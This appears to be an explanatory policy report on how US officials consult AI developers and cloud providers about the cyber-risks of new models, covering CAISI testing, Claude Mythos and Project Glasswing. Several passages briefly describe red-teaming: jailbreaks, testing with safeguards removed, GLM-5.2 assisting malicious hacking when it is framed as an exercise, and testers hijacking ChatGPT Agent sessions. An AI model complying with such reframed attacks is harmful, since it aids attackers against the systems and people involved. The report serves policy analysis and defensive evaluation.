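# How governments consult cloud providers and AI developers about the security risks of new models

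## Who consults whom before a model is released

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, and sometimes after, it talks to government officials about how people could misuse it. Officials also ask other firms, above all cloud providers, which rent out computing power and offer customers AI models through it. In this report, a consultation is any exchange in which officials ask for, or a company offers, information or judgement about a model's security risks. These consultations became publicly controversial in the United States in 2026, after the San Francisco company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic is one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, as are OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

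### From a trained model to general release

When training ends, only the developer can use the model. The developer's staff first test it for ordinary quality and for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers. They also add safeguards, using filters and further training to make the model refuse or divert dangerous requests. Outside testers from government institutes and private firms may then test it. Sometimes the developer next gives chosen organisations early access. General release usually follows at about the same time on the developer's own service and on the cloud providers' platforms, where many businesses and public agencies do their buying.

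Officials can take part at any of these steps. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to approach the government while a model is still under development and to give it access for up to 30 days before other early users. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for outside testing. Its May 2026 agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Tests with safeguards on show what the model will agree to do, while tests with them off show what a user might get out of it after a successful jailbreak,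 a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards.

While access to a model is limited, officials can help choose the recipients or object to one of them. They can also act after launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for the general public, on 9 June 2026, and that three days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence before any foreign national could use it.

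All of this assumes that the model stays on machines the developer or its partners control. But anyone can download an open-weight model's internal settings and change them, and the developer cannot take the model back. In August the White House told the major developers that its pre-release testing programme would leave out such models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The programme therefore omits the models whose security problems are hardest to fix when found after release.

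### Why hacking ability became the main concern

Some mistakes in large programs let an outsider read private data or take over the machine. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability and the code that takes advantage of it an exploit. Finding a new vulnerability in well-maintained software used to take a skilled person a long time, which limited how many attackers could do it. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) wrote that the newest models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with minimal human input. Herrera and Nolan wrote that Mythos found flaws in open-source code that human researchers had been examining for decades, and could combine several into a complete attack.

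The same ability is useful for defence. A bank's engineer might ask a model to find flaws in the bank's software in order to repair them, while a thief with a copy of the software might ask the same question about the same code in order to break in. A safeguard that blocks the question to stop the thief also takes a tool away from the engineer.

Attackers and defenders differ mostly in how much time they need. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else, and wait for everyone who runs the software to install it. A model may therefore reveal easy targets faster than defenders can fix them. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) explained the alarm over Mythos this way. Early access is an attempt to give selected defenders more time to make repairs.

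Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that people or machines will expose the flaws sooner or later and that a model only does it faster. He had used a less capable Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for payment, and he wanted the government to concentrate on hardening systems rather than on models. The advice is sound, but officials are worried about speed. There is less time to repair flaws when a thousand are found in an afternoon than when they come to light over ten years.

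### The positions a cloud provider can hold

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each meet officials in several roles, most visibly as hosts and resellers of other firms' models. They run the models in their own data centres and sell access to them, so they know who the customers are and can block them. All three sell Anthropic's Claude models this way, and Microsoft has long sold OpenAI's.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply computing to the government, including for classified work. Since December 2022 all three, along with Oracle, have held contracts under the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which covers every classification level. This work requires security-cleared staff and regular contact with the agencies, so the companies and agencies already know each other when a question about a new model comes up.

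As defenders, cloud providers see attacks on very many customers and have a lot of their own software to fix. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon and Microsoft were among the 12 launch partners that received Mythos first. Google has a large business tracking hackers, much of which came from Mandiant, a firm it bought in 2022.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also fund AI developers whose models compete with their own. Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic since 2023, Herrera and Nolan reported. Google also backs Anthropic. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Google trains the Gemini models, Microsoft the MAI models and Amazon the Nova family. When NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced new testing agreements on 5 May 2026, it listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI as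 developers, but not Amazon.

All three companies hold all five positions, in different proportions, and their interests in those positions conflict. An investor loses if officials restrict a model, while a rival may gain. A defender wants the model early, and a reseller wants it on sale. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the administration. Amazon was then Anthropic's tester, shareholder, reseller and competitor, but its public comment, that governments often seek its counsel on security risks, referred only to its standing as a cloud provider. Officials can check a technical finding by repeating the test, but they have no comparable way to check why a company raised it.

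### The American agencies

In the United States, CAISI and six other bodies share these consultations. CAISI has the most central role on paper, since the Commerce Department has named it industry's "primary point of contact" for testing.

| Body | Ordinary work | Part in consultations about models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Measures the abilities and security of AI systems | Signs voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests |
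| Commerce Department | Trade, standards and export controls | Oversees CAISI; can require a licence for exports |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Foreign signals intelligence; protection of classified networks | Its director decides which models exceed the classified threshold |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defence of civilian federal systems; help for operators of power, water and the like | Helps design the review framework; issues binding security directives to civilian agencies |
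| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | Coordination of cyber policy from the White House | Advises on the threshold and on which models exceed it |
| White House science office | Advice to the President on science and technology | Its director advises on the same two questions |
| Treasury | Public finance and the stability of the banking system | Helps lead the framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |

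CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present role when the Commerce Department renamed it. SSTI, an organisation that follows science policy, lists voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations among CAISI's tasks, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released to the public, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. On a web page updated on 30 September, NIST (2026) calls the office CAISSI and uses "SI" in place of "AI", but most documents from that year call it CAISI.

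CAISI's place in the Commerce Department is awkward. Howard Lutnick, the secretary, oversees both this testing office, which depends on the goodwill of companies, and an export power that can take their products off the market. It is also unclear whether he alone directs the office. In June, Senator Ted Budd raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) was addressed to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office.

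The NSA's duties are mixed in another way, because it both judges models and uses them. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, according to the questions the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) put to the nominee for the post. "We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean use through a company's own service, a copy inside a government system, or a model for testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not specify which, and he named no companies. The New York Times, whose reporting Defense One relayed, had found that the NSA was already trying out Mythos, both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could spot weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The second use gives the NSA a reason to want models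 early that has little to do with making their release safe.

CISA would be the natural agency to work with hospitals, local utilities and other civilian defenders, but it is short-staffed. The Brennan Center wrote that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

### Why Treasury has a leading part

Treasury's interest began when banks warned that advanced models could expose critical systems, including the Federal Reserve networks they use to pay one another, according to Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. One of these networks, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Private alternatives could not carry all of that traffic if Fedwire went down. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then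 chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the big banks to Treasury's headquarters to warn them about Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

Bessent's own energy was also a factor. FedScoop reported that he told an audience he was in contact with "all the large language model labs". Officials told Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*) that he complained in private that Cairncross was moving too slowly, and that the two clashed over the drafting of the June order.

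One drawback of the arrangement, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Washington research institute CSIS, is that Treasury leads the clearinghouse while the departments with most of the government's cyber expertise only advise. That is true of the clearinghouse, but the order makes Treasury, the NSA and CISA joint leads for the review of models. The Brennan Center believes the White House turned to Treasury to fill a gap created by its own cuts. This fits the state of CISA, though the banks' fears and Bessent's ambition would probably have brought Treasury in anyway.

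The division of labour shifted again in the autumn. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Its members include the vice president and the Treasury and defence secretaries, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. CISA has no visible place in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The charter it adopted on 15 October gives it until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early of breaches and jailbreaks. If it works, some of what now reaches Treasury or CAISI will go to the Pentagon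 first.

### Formal and informal channels

A formal channel is based on a document with some official standing, such as a signed agreement with CAISI, an executive order or an export licence. An informal channel is a call, meeting or request that produces no binding document and often leaves no public record.

Formal arrangements can be voluntary. Companies sign CAISI's agreements by choice, and Executive Order 14409 expressly rules out a mandatory licence for new models. Informal requests can be hard to refuse if a company sells to the government or fears its export powers. Mueller pointed to a report in The Information that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) cites "AI Governance by Phone Call", Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein's analysis of the June order and its background.

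Informal consultation can also lead to formal action very quickly. Jassy spoke to Bessent about Fable 5 on 11 June, and Lutnick's letter imposing export controls reached Anthropic shortly after 5 p.m. the next day. Executive orders are published in the Federal Register, but the call and Bessent's April remarks to the bankers became public because people familiar with them talked to reporters.

### The reporting duty of 2023

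The United States briefly required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government, but now mostly invites them to. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to make these developers report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests, including tests of how well a model discovered software vulnerabilities and built exploits. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Models were covered even if they had safeguards. Commerce was also to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers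 who trained large models on their machines, and Treasury had to publish advice for banks on cyber risks from AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Some accounts, including McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, date the change to Executive Order 14179, which came three days later. Under the order of June 2026, the government again seeks early knowledge of powerful models, but developers can choose whether to provide it.

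## Testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI's agreements are the longest-running formal channel for consulting developers about new models in the United States. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when the office was still called the US AI Safety Institute. These memoranda of understanding gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. The institute and its British counterpart tested two models before release and published joint reports on them, the first on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and the second on OpenAI's o1 in December.

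The agreements outlasted the administration that made them. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the two older agreements had been renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson described them as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST announced the agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders cannot tell what changed in the renegotiation or whether all five companies accepted the same terms. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says its agreement covers tests of the company's frontier models and their safeguards, and that Microsoft made a parallel agreement with the British institute.

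Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the government's website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported that the Commerce Department's link led to an error message on 11 May and later redirected to CAISI's site. Neither Commerce nor the White House gave a reason at the time. Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, later reported that, according to CNN's sources, the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with the executive order Trump was about to sign. The text survives in a bulletin that NIST had already emailed to subscribers. Nothing suggests that the agreements lapsed.

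### Meta and Amazon

Meta was the most obvious company still without an agreement. In June, officials emailed Meta to press it to submit its most capable models for review, according to a New York Times report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*. Stanciuc called the reviews voluntary, "at least in name". Herald Business reported that the other five companies had already given CAISI their latest models. Meta had launched its newest model, Muse Spark, in April without an agreement.

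Meta replied, "We hope to sign the agreement soon", which became the headline of Hale (2026). No public confirmation of a signature seems to have followed, and at the end of August Gold still listed only the other five companies. This is weak evidence that Meta stayed out, because by then the White House had told CAISI to stop communicating with the public, so an agreement signed in July could easily have gone unannounced.

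Amazon's position is even less clear. NIST did not name it in May, and no agreement between Amazon and CAISI is publicly known. Press accounts in June described Meta as the only major American developer outside the arrangement, which implies that they did not count Amazon as a major developer, despite its Nova models. The May announcement also does not mention hosting other firms' models. Amazon could therefore sell Claude to thousands of businesses and test it for weaknesses without a standing arrangement to report its findings to CAISI.

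### How CAISI tests a model

OpenAI disclosed that it had given the government early access to GPT-5.5. CAISI later described how it tested that model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese competitor. GPT-5.5 was already on sale by then, so the report does not show how OpenAI had set up the pre-release copy, but it is still a good guide to what a developer provides for government testing.

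OpenAI did not have to give CAISI the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would most want to steal. CAISI's staff instead questioned GPT-5.5 through a cloud service, as they did with Anthropic's models. They put copies of the Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download, on their own cloud servers. CAISI did not name the cloud companies in either case. The May agreements also allow tests in classified environments, but NIST has not said whether a developer must then install its model on a government machine.

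OpenAI also gave CAISI a version of GPT-5.5 that its customers could not buy. CAISI tested the model's abilities without the filters that monitor conversations and can block them, then used the public configuration, with the filters on, to test its safeguards. The refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model stayed in place in both sets of tests, so CAISI did not test GPT-5.5 with all its safeguards removed, although NIST wrote in May that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Someone who stole the weights and trained the refusals away might therefore get more out of the model than CAISI did.

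CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security who regularly comment on evaluations and may take part in them. NIST's page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as partners. NIST has not published which partners helped test which models. Gold reported that after the May deletion CAISI's staff were not allowed even to meet with other agencies, so the arrangement may have worked badly for part of 2026.

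CAISI's feedback to developers is mostly private. NIST wrote only that the agreements support "information-sharing" and "voluntary product improvements". OpenAI gave a rare example in September 2025, when it said CAISI's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacked the model, the testers could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

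CAISI cannot delay a release. It can raise concerns about a model with the company and with Lutnick, who has legal powers over exports, but the company decides whether to wait. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that for this reason American vetting "has little influence over real outcomes". That seems right about launch decisions but too harsh about product security, because the ChatGPT Agent repair was a real outcome, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want it.

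### The assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, and NIST published it nine days later. CAISI tested the model on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic or rule-based scoring, and compared it with American models and another Chinese one.

The hardest hacking test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the program and the official fix, which shows where the flaw is. It must build the most powerful attack it can. The 16 possible achievements range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the share achieved across all the flaws. A second test, CTF-Archive, consists of difficult hacking puzzles from a university training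 platform. CAISI also measured ordinary programming, partly with PortBench, a private benchmark in which the model rewrites a program in another language and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

| Benchmark (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks on browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
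| PortBench: rewriting programs (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

To compare models released at different times, CAISI combines many such results into one scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it has ten-to-one odds, or about a 91% chance. On this scale, GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, but that it was still well behind the best closed American models.

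CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. Staff sent the model 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, first on their own and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them both times. But it never refused when staff presented the same kind of work as a technical exercise, using ten ExploitBench tasks with up to 300 steps each.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI built a private programming benchmark whose tasks could not have been in GLM-5.2's training data, and found the model significantly weaker on it than the older Opus 4.6. Models can learn the answers to public benchmarks, by accident or otherwise. The table is consistent with this, since GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on the public programming test and by 19 on the private one. A government tester can use private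 questions to catch inflated claims, but outsiders cannot repeat the test without access to those questions.

### How much of the work is public

NIST has not listed the 40 or so evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026, and most have not been published. There are at least five published reports, including the two joint reports of 2024 and the report on GLM-5.2. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd cites the other two, which evaluate DeepSeek's models from September 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 1 May 2026. The three later reports all cover Chinese models that anyone could already download. The public learned how well GPT-5.5 could attack a browser from the GLM-5.2 report, which includes American models for comparison.

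The pause in publishing that prompted Budd's letter was to last while the administration carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Yet on 17 July NIST released the GLM-5.2 findings in its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Either the pause had exceptions or someone lifted it for a report that showed a Chinese company trailing American ones. In November the office was still not publishing its research, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

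Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and companies build on them. There is decent reason to withhold some results, since a report that a forthcoming model can break into a particular program would show attackers where to look before anyone had fixed the flaw. But that risk hardly justifies withholding overall scores, which CAISI published for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in July without apparent harm.

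### Why many companies prefer CAISI

Gold reported that much of the industry wants CAISI to be the government's main contact for testing because it has technical staff and agreements already in place. Some tests also need a government tester. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that a company cannot easily find out whether its model knows classified information and might leak it. The company's staff would not be allowed to see the right answers.

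CAISI's methods are also fairly easy to check. In the GLM-5.2 report, it named the hardware, the settings and most of the benchmarks, and it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to make sure it had set the model up properly. When CAISI left out a formatting instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, the scores fell by 5 to 10%. A careless tester could easily mistake a badly configured model for a weak one, and might then tell officials that the model was no cause for concern.

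The NSA, which is also to run a classified benchmark under the June order, is CAISI's main rival for the testing role. It has far greater resources, and some officials want to route the testing through it. In May the national cyber director proposed giving the role to a centre under the Director of National Intelligence instead, according to Lawfare. People who favour CAISI told CNN that it alone has the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. For example, an OpenAI engineer without a security clearance would be unable to read a classified report on a flaw she was supposed to fix, whereas CAISI, as a civilian office, can send her the report.

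Companies also have a self-interested reason to like CAISI, since it cannot stop them from releasing a model. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI urged policymakers to give the office more money and support. The request was probably sincere, but a developer would naturally prefer a well-funded adviser to a regulator.

### Staff, time and the missing pass mark

CAISI is very small for its workload. It has about 30 people and less than $15 million a year, according to Gold, while the Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Five companies now send it models, some sending several a year, and it also assesses Chinese models without being asked.

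The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Testers can run benchmarks without a permanent director, but it is harder for them to give a chief executive bad news or to hire people who could earn many times more at the companies they examine.

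The amount of time companies give CAISI to test a model before launch is not public. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, finished 22 days after the model's release, gives a rough idea of how long an assessment takes. That would fit within the 30 days of early government access suggested in the June order and leave the developer about a week to respond. But CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it freely. An unreleased model may still be changing during the tests, and its developer may be reluctant to delay a launch for another experiment.

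CAISI has also not published a score above which a company should hold a model back. Its reports compare models with one another. The table shows why choosing a threshold would be difficult. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at attacking browser flaws, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the hacking puzzles, by a margin small enough to be chance. A 50% limit would have caught only Mythos Preview on the browser test, but both models on the puzzles. Still, without a published threshold, developers cannot know in advance what result would alarm officials, and the public cannot tell afterwards whether officials ignored an alarming result.

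The testing also depends on the companies' goodwill. A developer can decline to sign, as Meta did for nearly two years after the first agreements, or sign and then hand over a model late. The government can email a company to press it to take part, but the June order creates no penalty for refusing. The need for goodwill also limits what CAISI can do with its findings, because a company it embarrassed in public might be slower to send its next model.

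The White House has become more closely involved with the office since the autumn. In October the administration was planning to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Lutnick had invited the two men in April to manage the office jointly with him, which probably explains why Budd sent them his letter. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. By November staff were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Supporters of the change hope it will bring CAISI more attention and money, while critics fear political staff could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. The critics have the better evidence so far, because the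 White House had the May announcement taken down.

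## Calls to chief executives and early access to Claude Mythos Preview

CAISI's tests take weeks of technical work, but in the spring of 2026 some of the administration's most senior people took up the security of a new model themselves, mainly by talking to chief executives. The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

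Anthropic was suing the government at the time. It had used its ties with Amazon to become the first company to get into classified systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Then the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed any lawful use of Claude, and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that no American business had received before, according to Herrera and Nolan. It bars the armed forces from using Claude and bars contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. In the week of the Mythos announcement, an appeals court declined, for the time being, to suspend the label, Bloomberg Government reported. Trump's wider order was on hold by mid-April, according to Axios' *Scoop*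 (2026).

### What Anthropic told officials

Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government before it gave Mythos to anyone outside the company, an Anthropic official said in Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). The briefings covered what the model could do for attackers and defenders, and the agencies involved included CISA and CAISI. Anthropic had also privately warned top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks more likely, according to an Axios report cited by Fortune (2026).

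The company has not said when the briefings began. According to its announcement, many of its partners had been using the model "for several weeks" by 7 April. If the briefings did come before the partners' access, they probably started by mid-March, soon after the break with the Pentagon.

Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic or people close to it. A company chooses what to show in a briefing, and officials who only listen cannot find what it left out. Some agencies, such as the NSA, also had an interest in using the model against foreign networks. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov that she expected an argument over this because a flaw in an adversary's network may also exist in American networks, where an agency that exploits it abroad has to defend against it.

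It is also unclear who decided to keep Mythos from the public. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold it back "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned discussions with officials but no such agreement. It said it was withholding the model because it still had to develop safeguards able to block the most dangerous output. Both accounts may be true, but whether a release depended on the government or on Anthropic's own safeguards mattered a great deal two months later, when the company put Fable 5 on sale.

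### The call with Vance and Bessent

About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of several technology companies by phone about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. CNBC first reported this on 10 April, citing two people who asked for anonymity, and Varghese relayed the report for Reuters in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*. The participants also discussed what to do if models began to favour attackers, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*.

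All the accounts put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the call with Sundar Pichai of Google's parent Alphabet, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. CNBC also listed the heads of two security companies, Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks and George Kurtz of CrowdStrike. Elon Musk is missing from Varghese's list but appears in heise online's, although both draw on the same CNBC report. The Wall Street Journal also named Musk in a May article, which Sarkariforms reposted as *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. Musk was probably on the call and left out when Reuters shortened the list. The Journal added Cairncross and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, on the government's side.

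None of these accounts mentions Jassy or anyone else from Amazon. This suggests Amazon was absent but does not prove it, because the Journal's list is openly incomplete. The participants appear to have been companies that train leading models, plus two security specialists, and Amazon fits neither group well. Google and Microsoft, which are also cloud providers, would have qualified as developers. If Amazon was absent, officials spoke to two of the three big cloud providers but not to the one with the closest ties to Anthropic.

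The date of Vance's call with the tech chief executives is uncertain. CNBC's account puts it at the very end of March or the start of April. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts it in the week when Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had got into Mythos through an outside vendor, most likely after the launch. Either TheWrap has the wrong week or Vance held two calls with nearly the same people.

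The Journal's sources described Vance as alarmed. He had recently attended a White House briefing on what the new models could do, and he told the executives that attacks could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments were not equipped to protect. "We all need to work together on this," he said. The Journal traced much of what followed to this call, including Cairncross's appointment to lead the response to Mythos and early work on an executive order.

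### The meeting with the banks

Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. According to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*, the bankers were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest lenders, and had gathered for a dinner when they were summoned to the Treasury. The chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs came. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, the only bank Anthropic had named as a launch partner, could not attend.

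Officials urged the banks to take precautions, according to a source in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. Citing Bloomberg, heise online reported that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had access to Anthropic's newest model, and that the government had also asked them to use it to look for vulnerabilities. Meanwhile, another part of the administration was defending in court its finding that Anthropic was a security risk.

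Some people who spoke to Bloomberg Government took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to the dispute with Anthropic. His presence also mattered in practice, because the Federal Reserve has examiners who know the banks' operations, and regulators already require banks to hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks. If a bank ignored the warning, its supervisors could ask about it at the next inspection, but Vance had no similar power over the technology companies.

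### What a call among chief executives can do

Officials can arrange a call quickly. They gathered the bank chiefs at a few hours' or days' notice, far sooner than CAISI could have tested a model. A call also lets competitors hear the same warning together, from someone they cannot easily ignore, so each knows the others have heard it. A chief executive can then assign engineers to repairs the same afternoon, which the company's liaison with a testing office usually cannot do.

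Vance and Bessent could not test Mythos over the phone, so they had to take Amodei's claims largely on trust or ask the other guests, who were not neutral. Altman and Musk were competitors, and Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were about to become Anthropic's launch partners and may already have been using the model. The disagreement inside the administration continued after the call, though test results might have settled some of it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, complained on a podcast that people were treating Mythos like "some existential threat". He thought it was not one if everyone used the tools to improve their security. One official told Axios that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

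Neither the government nor the companies published a list of participants in the call or any promises the executives made. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the executives kept any promises, and even reports of whether Musk took part depend on which unnamed source the reporter reached.

Vance was worried about small banks, hospitals and water plants, but officials spoke to the largest technology companies and banks. Starting there was reasonable because those firms make or run much of the software that smaller organisations depend on, but it left the most exposed people to hear about the problem second-hand.

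### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its early access programme for defenders Project Glasswing. Each time Anthropic wanted to add organisations, it discussed with officials who could be trusted with the model, so the programme was also a continuing consultation.

Anthropic listed 12 launch partners: itself, Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud business), Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other American organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined. Herrera and Nolan reported that Anthropic chose these 40 or so in consultation with security agencies. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use and promised a public report on the lessons within 90 days.

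The three big cloud providers in the programme used the model for defence and also hosted it for other participants, who could reach it through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, or directly from Anthropic. Amy Herzog, security chief of Amazon Web Services, told SecurityBrief that her teams were running Mythos on critical code and helping to "harden" the model itself. So although Amazon was apparently absent from Vance's call, it had worked on Mythos well before its chief executive raised a related model with Bessent.

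Government agencies soon wanted access too. The White House budget office emailed those that asked to say it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Both sides tried to keep Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon separate from its dealings with the rest of the government. An official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic.

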